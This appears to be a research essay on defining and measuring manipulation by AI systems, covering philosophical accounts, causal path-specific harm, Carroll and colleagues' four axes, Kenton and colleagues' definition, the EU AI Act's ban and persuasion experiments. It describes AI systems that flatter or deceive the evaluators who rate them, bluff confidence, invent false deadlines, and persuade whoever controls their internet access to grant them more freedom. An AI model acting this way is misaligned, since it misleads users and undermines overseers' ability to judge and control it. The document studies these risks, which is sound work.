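Sarah Buss doubts that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may require some manipulation.

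Buss is right that the user still made a choice. But if she cancelled a trip to finish her tax return, the false deadline made it harder for her to plan the week around her own priorities. The encyclopedia suggests a broader notion of autonomy that includes the ability to achieve one's own ends, which false beliefs can reduce. Defenders of autonomy can also say that manipulation in love isn't wrongful if people would consent to it. This seems fair, but it is a claim about when manipulation is wrong. If some manipulation leaves autonomy intact, a loss of autonomy can't be what makes an influence manipulative.

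Manipulation can even increase someone's autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She may have a little less control over her choice at the time but much more control over her life a year later, so the result depends on when we measure her autonomy. It also depends on what we compare the manipulation with. If honest encouragement would have worked just as well, the manipulation reduced her control over the choice without giving her any more control later.

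Renzo objects to paternalistic manipulation for a different reason. Even if Irving only wants Tonya to achieve her own goal, he imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This objection would apply even if the manipulation made her better off in every way.

### Harm along particular paths

The basic formula misses some obvious harms. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula implies that Alice didn't harm him. It also implies that an AI doesn't harm a user by telling her a false rumour that she would otherwise have heard from a friend that afternoon.

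Richens and colleagues solve this by restricting harm to certain causal paths. We imagine that the AI said nothing but keep the friend's behaviour as it actually was. The friend didn't mention the rumour, because the user already knew it. If neither the AI nor the friend had told the user, she wouldn't have believed the rumour, so the AI did harm her along the path that doesn't go through the friend.

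It isn't always clear when to restrict the paths like this. Suppose a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking $2. Now suppose someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues point out that these cases have the same causal model, but that intuitively only the thief harms Bob. They get this result by blocking the path through the second thief and leaving the path through the torturer open.

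Beckers and colleagues object that letting modellers choose paths gives them too much freedom to get the answer they want. Their own definition requires no such choice. It counts an action as harmful if it actually caused an outcome below the default level when an alternative could have caused a better one, and it lets us hold other variables at their actual values when we check this. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have been shot either way, but the definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets us hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, and in that case a rescue would have succeeded.

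For persuasion, we at least have some idea in advance of which causal paths are suspicious. Suppose the AI's physics answer is wrong, and accepting it would harm the evaluator by 1 unit. Adding a confident tone to the evidence raises the probability that she accepts the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, so the expected harm through felt authority is 0.4 units. If the answer is right and accepting it would benefit her by 1 unit, the expected benefit through the same path is 0.4 units.

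Measuring harm this way lets us distinguish honest confidence from bluffing, which we couldn't do with the bypass effect. The two AIs from earlier are both right half the time and sound confident in 80% of their right answers. The honest one also sounds confident in 20% of its wrong answers, and the bluffer in 80%. If both always include evidence, the expected harm through felt authority is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 per answer for the honest AI and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the bluffer. The expected benefit is 0.16 for both, so the bluffer's confidence is expected to do as much harm as good.

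Counting only harm that comes through felt authority also excludes the honest advice about healthy eating, because its bad effects come from the reasons the AI gave. But no choice of causal paths makes the false deadline count as harmful, because the lie works through a false belief and the user is better off for having believed it.

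## Combined definitions: Carroll and colleagues' four axes, and the European Union's ban

Harm, bypassed deliberation, a hidden tactic or a self-interested aim can't identify manipulation alone, so some definitions combine several conditions. Carroll and colleagues' early definition and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI require all of their conditions, so they miss any manipulation that fails to meet one. A definition that requires covertness, for example, misses open guilt trips. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires only one of its conditions, so it includes any harmless influence that meets one.

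### The four axes

Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that no designer intended, rather than people's deliberate use of AI to manipulate others, as in disinformation campaigns. An AI that learns from human writing can pick up manipulative tactics from it. Manipulation may also be the best way to achieve the objective that the designers chose. For example, designers might reward a video recommender for the time people spend watching. Without anyone at the company planning it, the recommender might then start someone on a ten-part series, because people who have already sat through four parts feel they should finish, whether or not they enjoy it.

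Evidence about such cases is scarce, partly because the companies that run these systems hold the data and have little reason to let outsiders publish embarrassing results. Carroll and colleagues therefore start by sorting possible definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

The incentive axis concerns whether influencing people would increase the AI's reward. This depends on how much power the AI has over people and how far ahead it plans. A recommender can hardly radicalise someone with a single video, but it might with hundreds. The axis is useful because a developer can look for incentives before the AI has talked to anyone. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that an incentive is neither sufficient for manipulation, since the AI may not act on it, nor necessary.

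Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues discuss formal definitions of intent based on guaranteed outcomes, as well as a proposal by co-author Hal Ashton that borrows from criminal law. On Ashton's proposal, an AI intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. The first two conditions seem easy to check. Foresight and benefit are harder to check without access to the AI's objective and its model of the world. Since there is no agreed test for intent, a definition that required it would be difficult to apply. Financial regulators already face this problem. Manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in some markets, but not in the United Kingdom.

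Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways in which an AI is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people directly, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether an AI changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Even the developers may not know what a system is doing. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, assuming that those who understand it better are harder to influence covertly. This is only a rough substitute, because someone can understand a recommender in general and still miss how it is influencing them on a particular occasion.

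Harm is the reason most people care about manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues consider it too contentious to require in a definition. Someone would have to decide which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are bad, and any answer that covered political beliefs would be controversial. A more cautious approach avoids this decision by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. An AI tutor that chooses the order of maths exercises to help a student learn would then count as manipulative, even if the student asked for that. Carroll and colleagues still think this approach is easier to defend when the stakes are high, because overlooking real manipulation then does more damage.

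Incentives and intent correspond to selection conditions, and covertness corresponds to a response condition. Harm combines a causal comparison with an outside standard. None of the four axes restricts how influence gets from the message to the verdict.

### The definition in the first version

In the first version of the paper, from March 2023, Carroll and colleagues also combined the axes into a one-sentence definition. Under this definition, an AI manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change that person, intentionally and covertly. The definition doesn't require harm, and the words "as if" mean it doesn't require an actual incentive either. It also covers failed attempts. Carroll and colleagues call it attempted manipulation when an AI plans to exploit a weakness that people turn out not to have.

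Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that everything an AI does looks like the pursuit of some incentive. Let x be the AI's actual behaviour, and define an objective f such that f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for any other behaviour y. The AI has then acted exactly as if it were pursuing f. They suggest counting only objectives that are considerably shorter to describe than the behaviour itself.

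For example, suppose an AI sends each of 1,000 evaluators the flattery most likely to work on them. The objective "get answers accepted" explains all 1,000 messages in three words. Now suppose it flatters one evaluator and sends random text to the other 999. An objective that explained this would have to single out that evaluator, so it would be about as long as a record of what the AI did. Carroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions about a recommender that just looks up its outputs in a table. They count it as manipulative if it covertly influences people in many different settings, but probably not if it does so to one person in one setting.

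Whether an AI's treatment of one evaluator counts as manipulation can therefore depend on how it treats everyone else. This makes sense if the goal is to find systems that will manipulate again. It is less satisfying for the evaluator, who received the same flattery in either case and may have believed it just as readily.

Tarsney quotes this definition and objects that "as if" brings back most of the difficulties of attributing intentions to machines. An AI's behaviour might push people consistently in one direction without fitting any coherent set of incentives. For example, an AI could flatter some voters, frighten others and confuse the rest, with no discernible plan, and leave most of them more favourable to one candidate. No short objective describes what it did, so it wouldn't count as manipulative under this definition, although an election official would surely want to know about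 it.

The conference version, published later in 2023, drops the one-sentence definition but keeps the four axes. Its conclusion still describes intent in terms of whether a system behaves as if it is reasoning and pursuing an incentive, so anyone who uses the intent axis still has to decide which objectives are simple enough to count.

### Awareness, assent and nagging

Carroll and colleagues still regard covertness as a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it, and coerced if they don't assent but are influenced anyway. On this view, only people who are unaware of an influence can be manipulated by it.

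A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone is a problem for this argument. The parent knows what the teenager is doing and has asked them to stop, so it would be odd to call this persuasion. But it isn't coercion either. Carroll and colleagues follow Allen Wood in describing coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the parent could put up with another evening of complaints.

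The argument also gives the wrong result for some honest persuasion. Suppose an evaluator has decided to reject the physics answer and doesn't want to hear any more about it. The AI sends a derivation anyway. She reads it, can't find a mistake and reluctantly accepts the answer. She was aware of the influence, didn't assent to it and was successfully influenced, so the argument implies that the AI coerced her, when in fact it convinced her with a good derivation that she would rather not have read.

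One problem is that "assent" could refer to the influence or to its result. The parent assents to buying the phone but not to the nagging, and the evaluator assents to the conclusion but not to receiving the derivation. If assent to the result is enough, the parent was persuaded, and if it isn't, the evaluator was coerced. Requiring meaningful assent to be a response to good reasons would separate the two cases, but the distinction between persuasion and other open influence would then depend on an account of good reasons and no longer on awareness.

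### Kenton and colleagues: any of three causes

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2021) avoids these problems by recognising several ways to manipulate someone. Its example is a person who wants to do one thing while an AI tries to get them to do another. The AI might charm them, make them feel guilty, undermine their confidence in their own judgement, suggest that their friends would disapprove, or threaten to stop talking to them. No single philosophical account easily covers all of these tactics.

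Kenton and colleagues' definition, which Tarsney quotes, requires that the person's response benefit the AI and result from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. An AI that nags would meet the pressure condition, whether or not the person notices. The definition doesn't require intent or harm, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

They include benefit to separate systematic manipulation from error. It is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator, but developers usually know what they trained an AI to maximise. Kenton and colleagues suggest using this training objective, or one inferred from how the AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney considers the training objective too narrow and thinks the inferred one raises most of the usual difficulties about attributing preferences to AIs.

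A different problem arises when an AI is trained for approval, because it then benefits from every answer people accept, including the ones it gets wrong by accident. The language model that sincerely said there was a seahorse emoji made a mistake. But if its user believed it and gave the answer a good rating, the definition counts the exchange as manipulation, because the user acquired a false belief and responded in a way that benefited the model.

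In causal terms, the benefit clause requires the person's response to affect the AI's reward. To exclude mistakes, we would also need this effect to explain why the AI sent the message, which is a selection condition. We could test it by retraining the AI without the reward for acceptance and seeing whether it still told people about the emoji.

The three causes make the definition very broad, as Kenton and colleagues admit. It includes frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, jokes that rely on a moment's false belief, and plot twists. They suggest that some entertainment might be exempt if the AI makes clear that it is entertaining people. Otherwise, like a security team, they would rather know about every such case, even those that are good for the person.

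This attitude suits the two dangers that worry them most. An AI might manipulate the people who rate its answers, or persuade someone who controls its internet access to give it more freedom. A false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed case could be serious. But the same definition would do damage as a penalty in training, because an AI that avoided everything it covers couldn't, for example, write a decent detective story.

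### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the 2024 text of the Act. The European Commission published its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* two days later. The guidelines show how the Commission understands the ban, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

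Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who sells, deploys or uses an AI system, provided that all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that people would not otherwise have taken.
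4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission interprets it as covering techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. This leaves open what counts as undermining them, which philosophical accounts of manipulation try to explain.

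A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative under the ban even if no human intended it to be. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues for the point that an AI may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and adds that it may also learn them by gaming human feedback. The ban doesn't cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. An authority would need something like the intent axis to distinguish incidental manipulation from the learned kind, and would face the same difficulties in applying it.

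The ban also applies when people know that an AI is trying to influence them but can't control or resist the effect. It could therefore cover an AI that nagged someone into a ruinous purchase. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that manipulation is covert "in most cases", which allows for cases like this where it is not.

Consent can make covert influence acceptable too. The Commission gives the example of an AI that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, which isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and the learner has freely agreed to it. A test based only on awareness in the moment would rule out these lessons, because the learner doesn't notice the individual stimuli. It would allow the nagging, because the parent notices it, even though only the learner has consented.

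### Objective, effect and failed attempts

The objective can belong to the company that made the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. In each case it is a selection condition. The ban requires either the objective or the effect, so the authorities don't have to prove intent. For example, suppose a company builds a chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but it exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water. If someone can be expected to have a heart attack as a result, the company's good intentions are no defence unless it also took suitable precautions.

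The Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm in every case. A bad objective alone is therefore not enough, even though the Act refers to the objective "or" the effect of distorting behaviour. The effects need only be likely, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt. If an AI tries to flatter people who are immune to flattery, the ban presumably doesn't apply, though Carroll and colleagues would call this attempted manipulation.

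### A path from technique to harm

Article 5(1)(a) describes a causal chain. The technique must distort behaviour *by* impairing the ability to decide, *thereby* causing a decision that leads to harm. Let I stand for the person's ability to make an informed decision, V for the decision and H for the harm. The influence must run along M → I → V → H. This is a path condition, so harm that reaches the person by another route doesn't count.

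Suppose an AI sells a risky investment and uses a countdown to tell users, falsely, that the offer ends in five minutes. It also offers them a genuine discount. Normally, 80% of users would compare the investment with others, but only 30% do so when they see the countdown. The table gives the probability that a user buys in this invented example.

| | Compares alternatives | Doesn't compare |
|---|---|---|
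| **No discount** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Discount** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without the countdown or the discount, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18% of users buy. With both, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 48% do. The discount alone would have raised the figure to 28%, so it accounts for 10 percentage points of the rise. The countdown accounts for the other 20, entirely because it leads fewer users to compare. Only the countdown's effect is relevant to the ban, because a real discount gives people a reason to buy and doesn't impair their judgement.

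The baseline here is what people would have done without the technique, which is how the Commission reads "otherwise". The countdown adds 20 points whether the discount is in place (48% − 28%) or not (38% − 18%). If the countdown and the discount interacted, as evidence and tone do in the physics example, these two figures would differ and an authority would have to choose between them.

Now suppose each buyer loses €3,000. The countdown then costs €600 per user on average, but €3,000 for each person who buys only because of it. The Commission says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, so the larger figure seems to be the one that matters. Whether it is significant depends, according to the Commission, on factors including how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

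### The parts that need a judgement

| Element | What a causal model can represent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Whether the influence depends on people not noticing it | Which techniques undermine autonomy |
| Objective | Whether the system would behave differently if distorting behaviour gained it nothing | Which incidental behaviour to excuse |
| Effect | How decisions change if we remove the technique | How large a change is "material" |
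| Impaired decision | How much of the change runs through people's ability to decide | What an informed decision requires |
| Significant harm | What follows from the changed decision | Which losses are significant, and which the company should have foreseen |

According to the Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might affect their own behaviour. Few people choosing a phone contract meet this standard even without an AI, so whether the ban applies depends mostly on whether the AI "appreciably" impairs their ability to decide. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it badly. This could cover a report like the one that mentions a single passing check out of eight.

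Consumer law also uses an imaginary "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant. Authorities ask how a technique would affect this person, and don't have to show that it affected any particular share of real customers. For AI, the Commission suggests using the average member of the group the system targets. It recognises that this may not work for an AI that tailors its messages to individuals, so it allows authorities to consider specific people instead. This is sensible, because such an AI could have no effect on the average person but still find the right words to sway each of the few who are easily frightened.

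Finally, the link between technique and harm depends partly on responsibility. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in a user's private life. A causal model can show that the depression contributed to the harm, but people must judge separately what the company should have anticipated.

### The definitions compared

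The definitions differ even on ordinary cases. In each row of this table, the AI plans its message to get the response and earns reward when it succeeds.

| What the AI does | Carroll and colleagues (first version) | Kenton and colleagues | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly imitates an evaluator's writing style to gain trust | Manipulative | Manipulative | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
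| Openly makes an evaluator feel guilty about rejecting an answer | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| Invents an early tax deadline that saves a user a fine | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not banned |
| Shows a smoker frightening photographs, and the smoker quits | Probably not manipulative | Manipulative | Not banned |
| Sends a sound derivation to a reluctant evaluator | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not banned |

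The ban isn't meant to define manipulation in general, so the invented deadline doesn't count against it. The open guilt trip is a more serious problem for Carroll and colleagues' first definition, as the photographs are for Kenton and colleagues' definition. Another clause could repair each definition, but it would probably have counterexamples of its own.

### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think this process will never end. In 1995, Felicia Ackerman argued that manipulativeness is combinatorially vague, meaning that several features count towards calling something manipulative, but no sharp line separates the combinations that are enough from those that are not. Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept, which he defended again in 2025, has a similar consequence.

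On such a view, we can still use a causal model to test for individual features: whether a message works only if the evaluator is unaware of the tactic, whether it makes her verdict less sensitive to the truth, and whether the AI would have sent something else if acceptance had earned it nothing. We can then report these features separately and say how closely the case resembles a clear one, since a rule that calls a message manipulative if it has at least three of them would be another definition with a sharp boundary. The published version of Carroll and colleagues' paper similarly gives four axes but no formula for combining them.

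The cluster view explains why so many definitions seem partly right. Its weakness is that defenders can call almost any counterexample a marginal case, so it is hard to see what would refute it. The view also doesn't help a regulator decide whether to fine someone. But a regulator can draw a line for a particular purpose without claiming that it marks the concept's true boundary, much as the law sets an age of adulthood.

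Others doubt that we need a definition at all. If Sophie Gibert is right that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, we can ask about that right directly. The invented tax deadline plausibly infringes the user's right not to be lied to, and we can object to it on that ground without deciding whether it was manipulative. This approach is attractive for developers, who could prohibit lying or concealing failed checks without defining manipulation in general. However, it requires a list of rights, which is an outside standard too, and people may disagree about whether anyone has a right not to be nagged.

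Carroll and colleagues report that Cass Sunstein once defined an act as manipulative if it was intentional and did too little to engage people's ability to reflect before choosing. By 2025 he had come to think that an exact definition may be unnecessary. Contract, consumer, employment and financial law already contain rules against particular manipulative practices, largely without such a definition.

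Rules of this kind are easy to check. If subscriptions take one click to start and an hour to cancel, a legislator can require companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. But Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI rewarded for keeping customers could rediscover many classic tricks of interface design by itself. It could also find new ones that no rule mentions yet. To recognise those, a regulator would need at least a rough idea of what the existing rules have in common.

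## Measuring how much influence a causal path carries

We could divide the influence of the physics answer between evidence and tone because we invented all the equations. Researchers studying real evaluators have to estimate these equations. A well-run experiment can show how much a message changes verdicts, but it usually shows much less about how the message changes them.

### What randomising the message shows

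Suppose researchers send the derivation in a confident tone to a randomly chosen half of their evaluators and the bare answer to the rest. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar, so the difference in their acceptance rates estimates the message's total effect, which is 0.7 in the running example. The researchers have to check that people don't drop out of one group more than the other, but they don't need to know why the message works.

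Measuring how much of the 0.7 came through felt authority is harder. The researchers could ask everyone who received the confident message whether it sounded authoritative, and compare the verdicts of those who said yes with those of the others, but nobody assigned that feeling at random. Suppose half of the evaluators are agreeable people, who feel the authority with probability 0.8 and, independently, accept the answer with probability 0.8. The other half are sceptics, for whom both probabilities are 0.2. The feeling has no effect on anyone's verdict, yet 68% of the people who felt it accept the answer, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

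Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a trial with the same difficulty. Researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people, chosen at random, to workshops on looking for work, and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to relieve depression partly by helping people find jobs. The researchers could measure the workshops' effect on depression, but they hadn't decided at random who found a job. People who were less depressed at the start probably found work more easily and were less depressed at the end.

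### Assumptions about mediators

When the message is random and the mediator is not, we can still estimate the effect through the mediator if three things are true:

1. We have measured everything that influences both the mediator and the verdict, apart from the message.
2. The message doesn't change any of these common causes.
3. Among evaluators with the same measured traits, the verdict someone would give after one message, at any fixed level of the mediator, is independent of how the mediator would respond to the other message.

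The third assumption is known as cross-world independence, because it relates what a person would do after one message to what the same person would feel after another. Let C be felt authority, m the actual message, m₀ the baseline, and x the traits that researchers measured beforehand. Under the three assumptions,

P(V(m₀, C(m)) = 1) = Σ P(V = 1 | m₀, c, x) × P(C = c | m, x) × P(x)

where the sum covers every value of c and x. The left-hand side is the probability of acceptance if evaluators received the baseline message but felt as much authority as the actual message would have given them. The right-hand side contains only quantities that researchers can observe. Subtracting the acceptance rate under the baseline gives the effect carried by felt authority.

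The formula also needs data on every combination of message and mediator it uses. In the running example, nobody who reads the bare answer feels any authority, so no evaluators would provide the data needed to estimate the first term.

If the exogenous variables in a structural causal model are independent of one another, the first two assumptions guarantee the third. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that such models are therefore more restrictive than they look, because no randomised experiment can verify cross-world independence. A persuasion experiment, for example, cannot have the same person read two messages as if each were the first.

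The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose everybody who gets the full message accepts the answer, and nobody who gets the bare answer does. The full message makes half of the evaluators feel authority. In a separate experiment, researchers produce the same feeling in people who have only the bare answer, and half of them accept it. Without the evidence, the feeling produced by the full message would have persuaded 50% of the evaluators if the people who feel authority are the ones who act on it, none if they are the other half, and 25% if the two tendencies are unrelated. These experiments can't distinguish the three cases, but sending the confident tone without the evidence would.

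### One variable on two paths

In some graphs, no experiment on the graph's variables can separate the effects of different paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which graphs have this problem. An effect is identifiable from experiments if the graph and the results of all possible experiments on its variables, with unlimited participants, determine the effect's value.

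For an example, suppose a message can make an evaluator interested in the question. Interested evaluators understand the evidence, and they also feel better disposed towards the answer, whatever they have understood. The message then reaches the verdict by two paths:

- message → interest → understanding → verdict (allowed)
- message → interest → verdict (disallowed)

To calculate the effect along the allowed path, we have to let understanding respond to the actual message while holding the other path at the baseline. We therefore have to use one value of interest when calculating understanding and possibly another when calculating goodwill.

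Avin and colleagues prove that this obstacle is real by constructing two models that predict the same result for every experiment but give different values for the effect. We can adapt their numbers to evaluators. The baseline message interests one third of evaluators, and the actual message interests two thirds. All evaluators who understand the evidence or are interested accept, and so do half of the rest. The two models differ only in which evaluators each message interests.

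| Which message interests the evaluator | Share in model A | Share in model B | Acceptance along the allowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the actual message | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the baseline | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last column is the probability of acceptance when understanding responds to the actual message and goodwill responds to the baseline. Its average is 1 in model A and 5/6 in model B. Acceptance under the baseline message is 2/3 in both models, so the effect through the allowed path is 1/3 in model A and 1/6 in model B.

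No experiment could tell us which model is correct, because both predict the same results whether researchers randomise the message, make people interested or bored, explain the evidence to some of them, or combine these interventions. Showing each person both messages in turn wouldn't settle it either, because they would already have read the first message when they saw the second.

The general theorem concerns any variable W, other than the message itself, for which all of the following hold:

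- an allowed path leads from the message to W
- an allowed path leads from W to the verdict
- a disallowed path also leads from W to the verdict

Experiments can't identify the effect along the allowed paths if there is such a variable. They can if there isn't one and no hidden variable affects more than one variable in the graph. Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with what appears to be a stray "no", which makes effects unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. Their discussion fits the original version, because they point out such a variable in a graph whose effects they have just called unidentifiable.

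Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness" because isolating the effect along one path would require W to respond to the message on that path but not on the other. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. We might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotic use. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

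The original graph of the physics answer contains no recanting witness because its two paths separate at the message. But if interest affects both paths, leaving it out of the graph doesn't solve the problem, because it becomes a hidden common cause. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the theorem to such cases, where several variables connected by hidden causes can together act as the witness.

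Researchers can still identify some effects when there is a witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with four paths, two of which run through the witness. Under standard assumptions, researchers can identify the effects along the other two paths and the combined effect of the two through the witness, but not how that combined effect divides between them. In the example with interest, both paths run through the witness, so we know the total effect is 1/6 but not how to divide it.

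Stronger assumptions can also supply the missing information. Avin and colleagues note that the problem disappears in linear models. In these models, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows, so we needn't know which people respond to which message. This is little help with verdicts that need both evidence and tone. Farquhar and colleagues say that one can assume the required independence in a simulated environment, and that milder assumptions sometimes give bounds. If each person's interest in one message were independent of their interest in the other, the effect in the example would be 2/9. Without that assumption, it could be between 1/6 and 1/3, with models A and B at the two extremes.

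### Do facts persuade because people understand them?

Large experiments on political persuasion have measured total effects more clearly than they have explained them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers told each model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

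Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by an average of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, although its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

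If people changed their minds because they understood and weighed these claims, most of the influence would meet a path condition that permits only evidence. But the researchers randomised the instruction, not the number of claims. A model that concentrates on facts may also write longer replies, organise them better or sound more authoritative, and any of these could account for part of the effect. The experiment firmly establishes the instruction's effect. Attributing that effect to information requires the assumptions about mediators, and attributing it to deliberation requires further assumptions about what people did with the information.

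The accuracy of the claims is more relevant to a response condition. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to make models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

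These figures describe the messages. We can't calculate here the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, which describes verdicts, because most political positions have no agreed right answer. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not a cause. The evidence is weak, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

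Election experiments in three countries found something similar. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques, and that those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so its influence didn't depend on a hidden aim. This matters for covertness accounts, though the influence may have depended on people not noticing which claims were false.

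A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to varying the number of claims. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, whom the AI beat by 4.6 points. The researchers then limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of a debater's, about 55 words after a minute and a half. Unrestricted replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. With the limit, checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points.

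Participants who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation were lower by just over half as much. This makes it more plausible that information matters, but the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once.

The researchers suggest three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two fit the path through evidence reasonably well. If the third is right, an evaluator could accept the answer without following any of the arguments, and the influence would be closer to M → C → V. The data can't distinguish these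 explanations, so the finding that information persuades doesn't establish whether the influence satisfies a path condition.

Some of their other results are concerning. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with how many of its claims were inaccurate. But emphatic language doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage over people. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less, and its advantage didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for both. This is some evidence against one version of the path through tone, but the researchers measured the wording and didn't randomise it.

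### Counting manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictional food supplements. They then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. For another, they gave it a hidden goal without asking for those cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

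They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% of the second's. They then measured whether people strengthened their beliefs, changed sides, would sign a petition, or would donate part of their bonus. Both models had more influence than the cards on three of these four measures, but the models didn't differ significantly from each other on any of them. In the investment task, however, the explicitly manipulative model more often strengthened people's existing beliefs, and in the health task it more often changed their minds.

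The cues may have had an effect that the policy results do not show. The researchers randomised the instruction to manipulate, so the comparison gives the total effect of that instruction. If the model used more threats and fewer good arguments, a gain through fear might have cancelled a loss through evidence. A path condition could then fail even though the total effect was zero.

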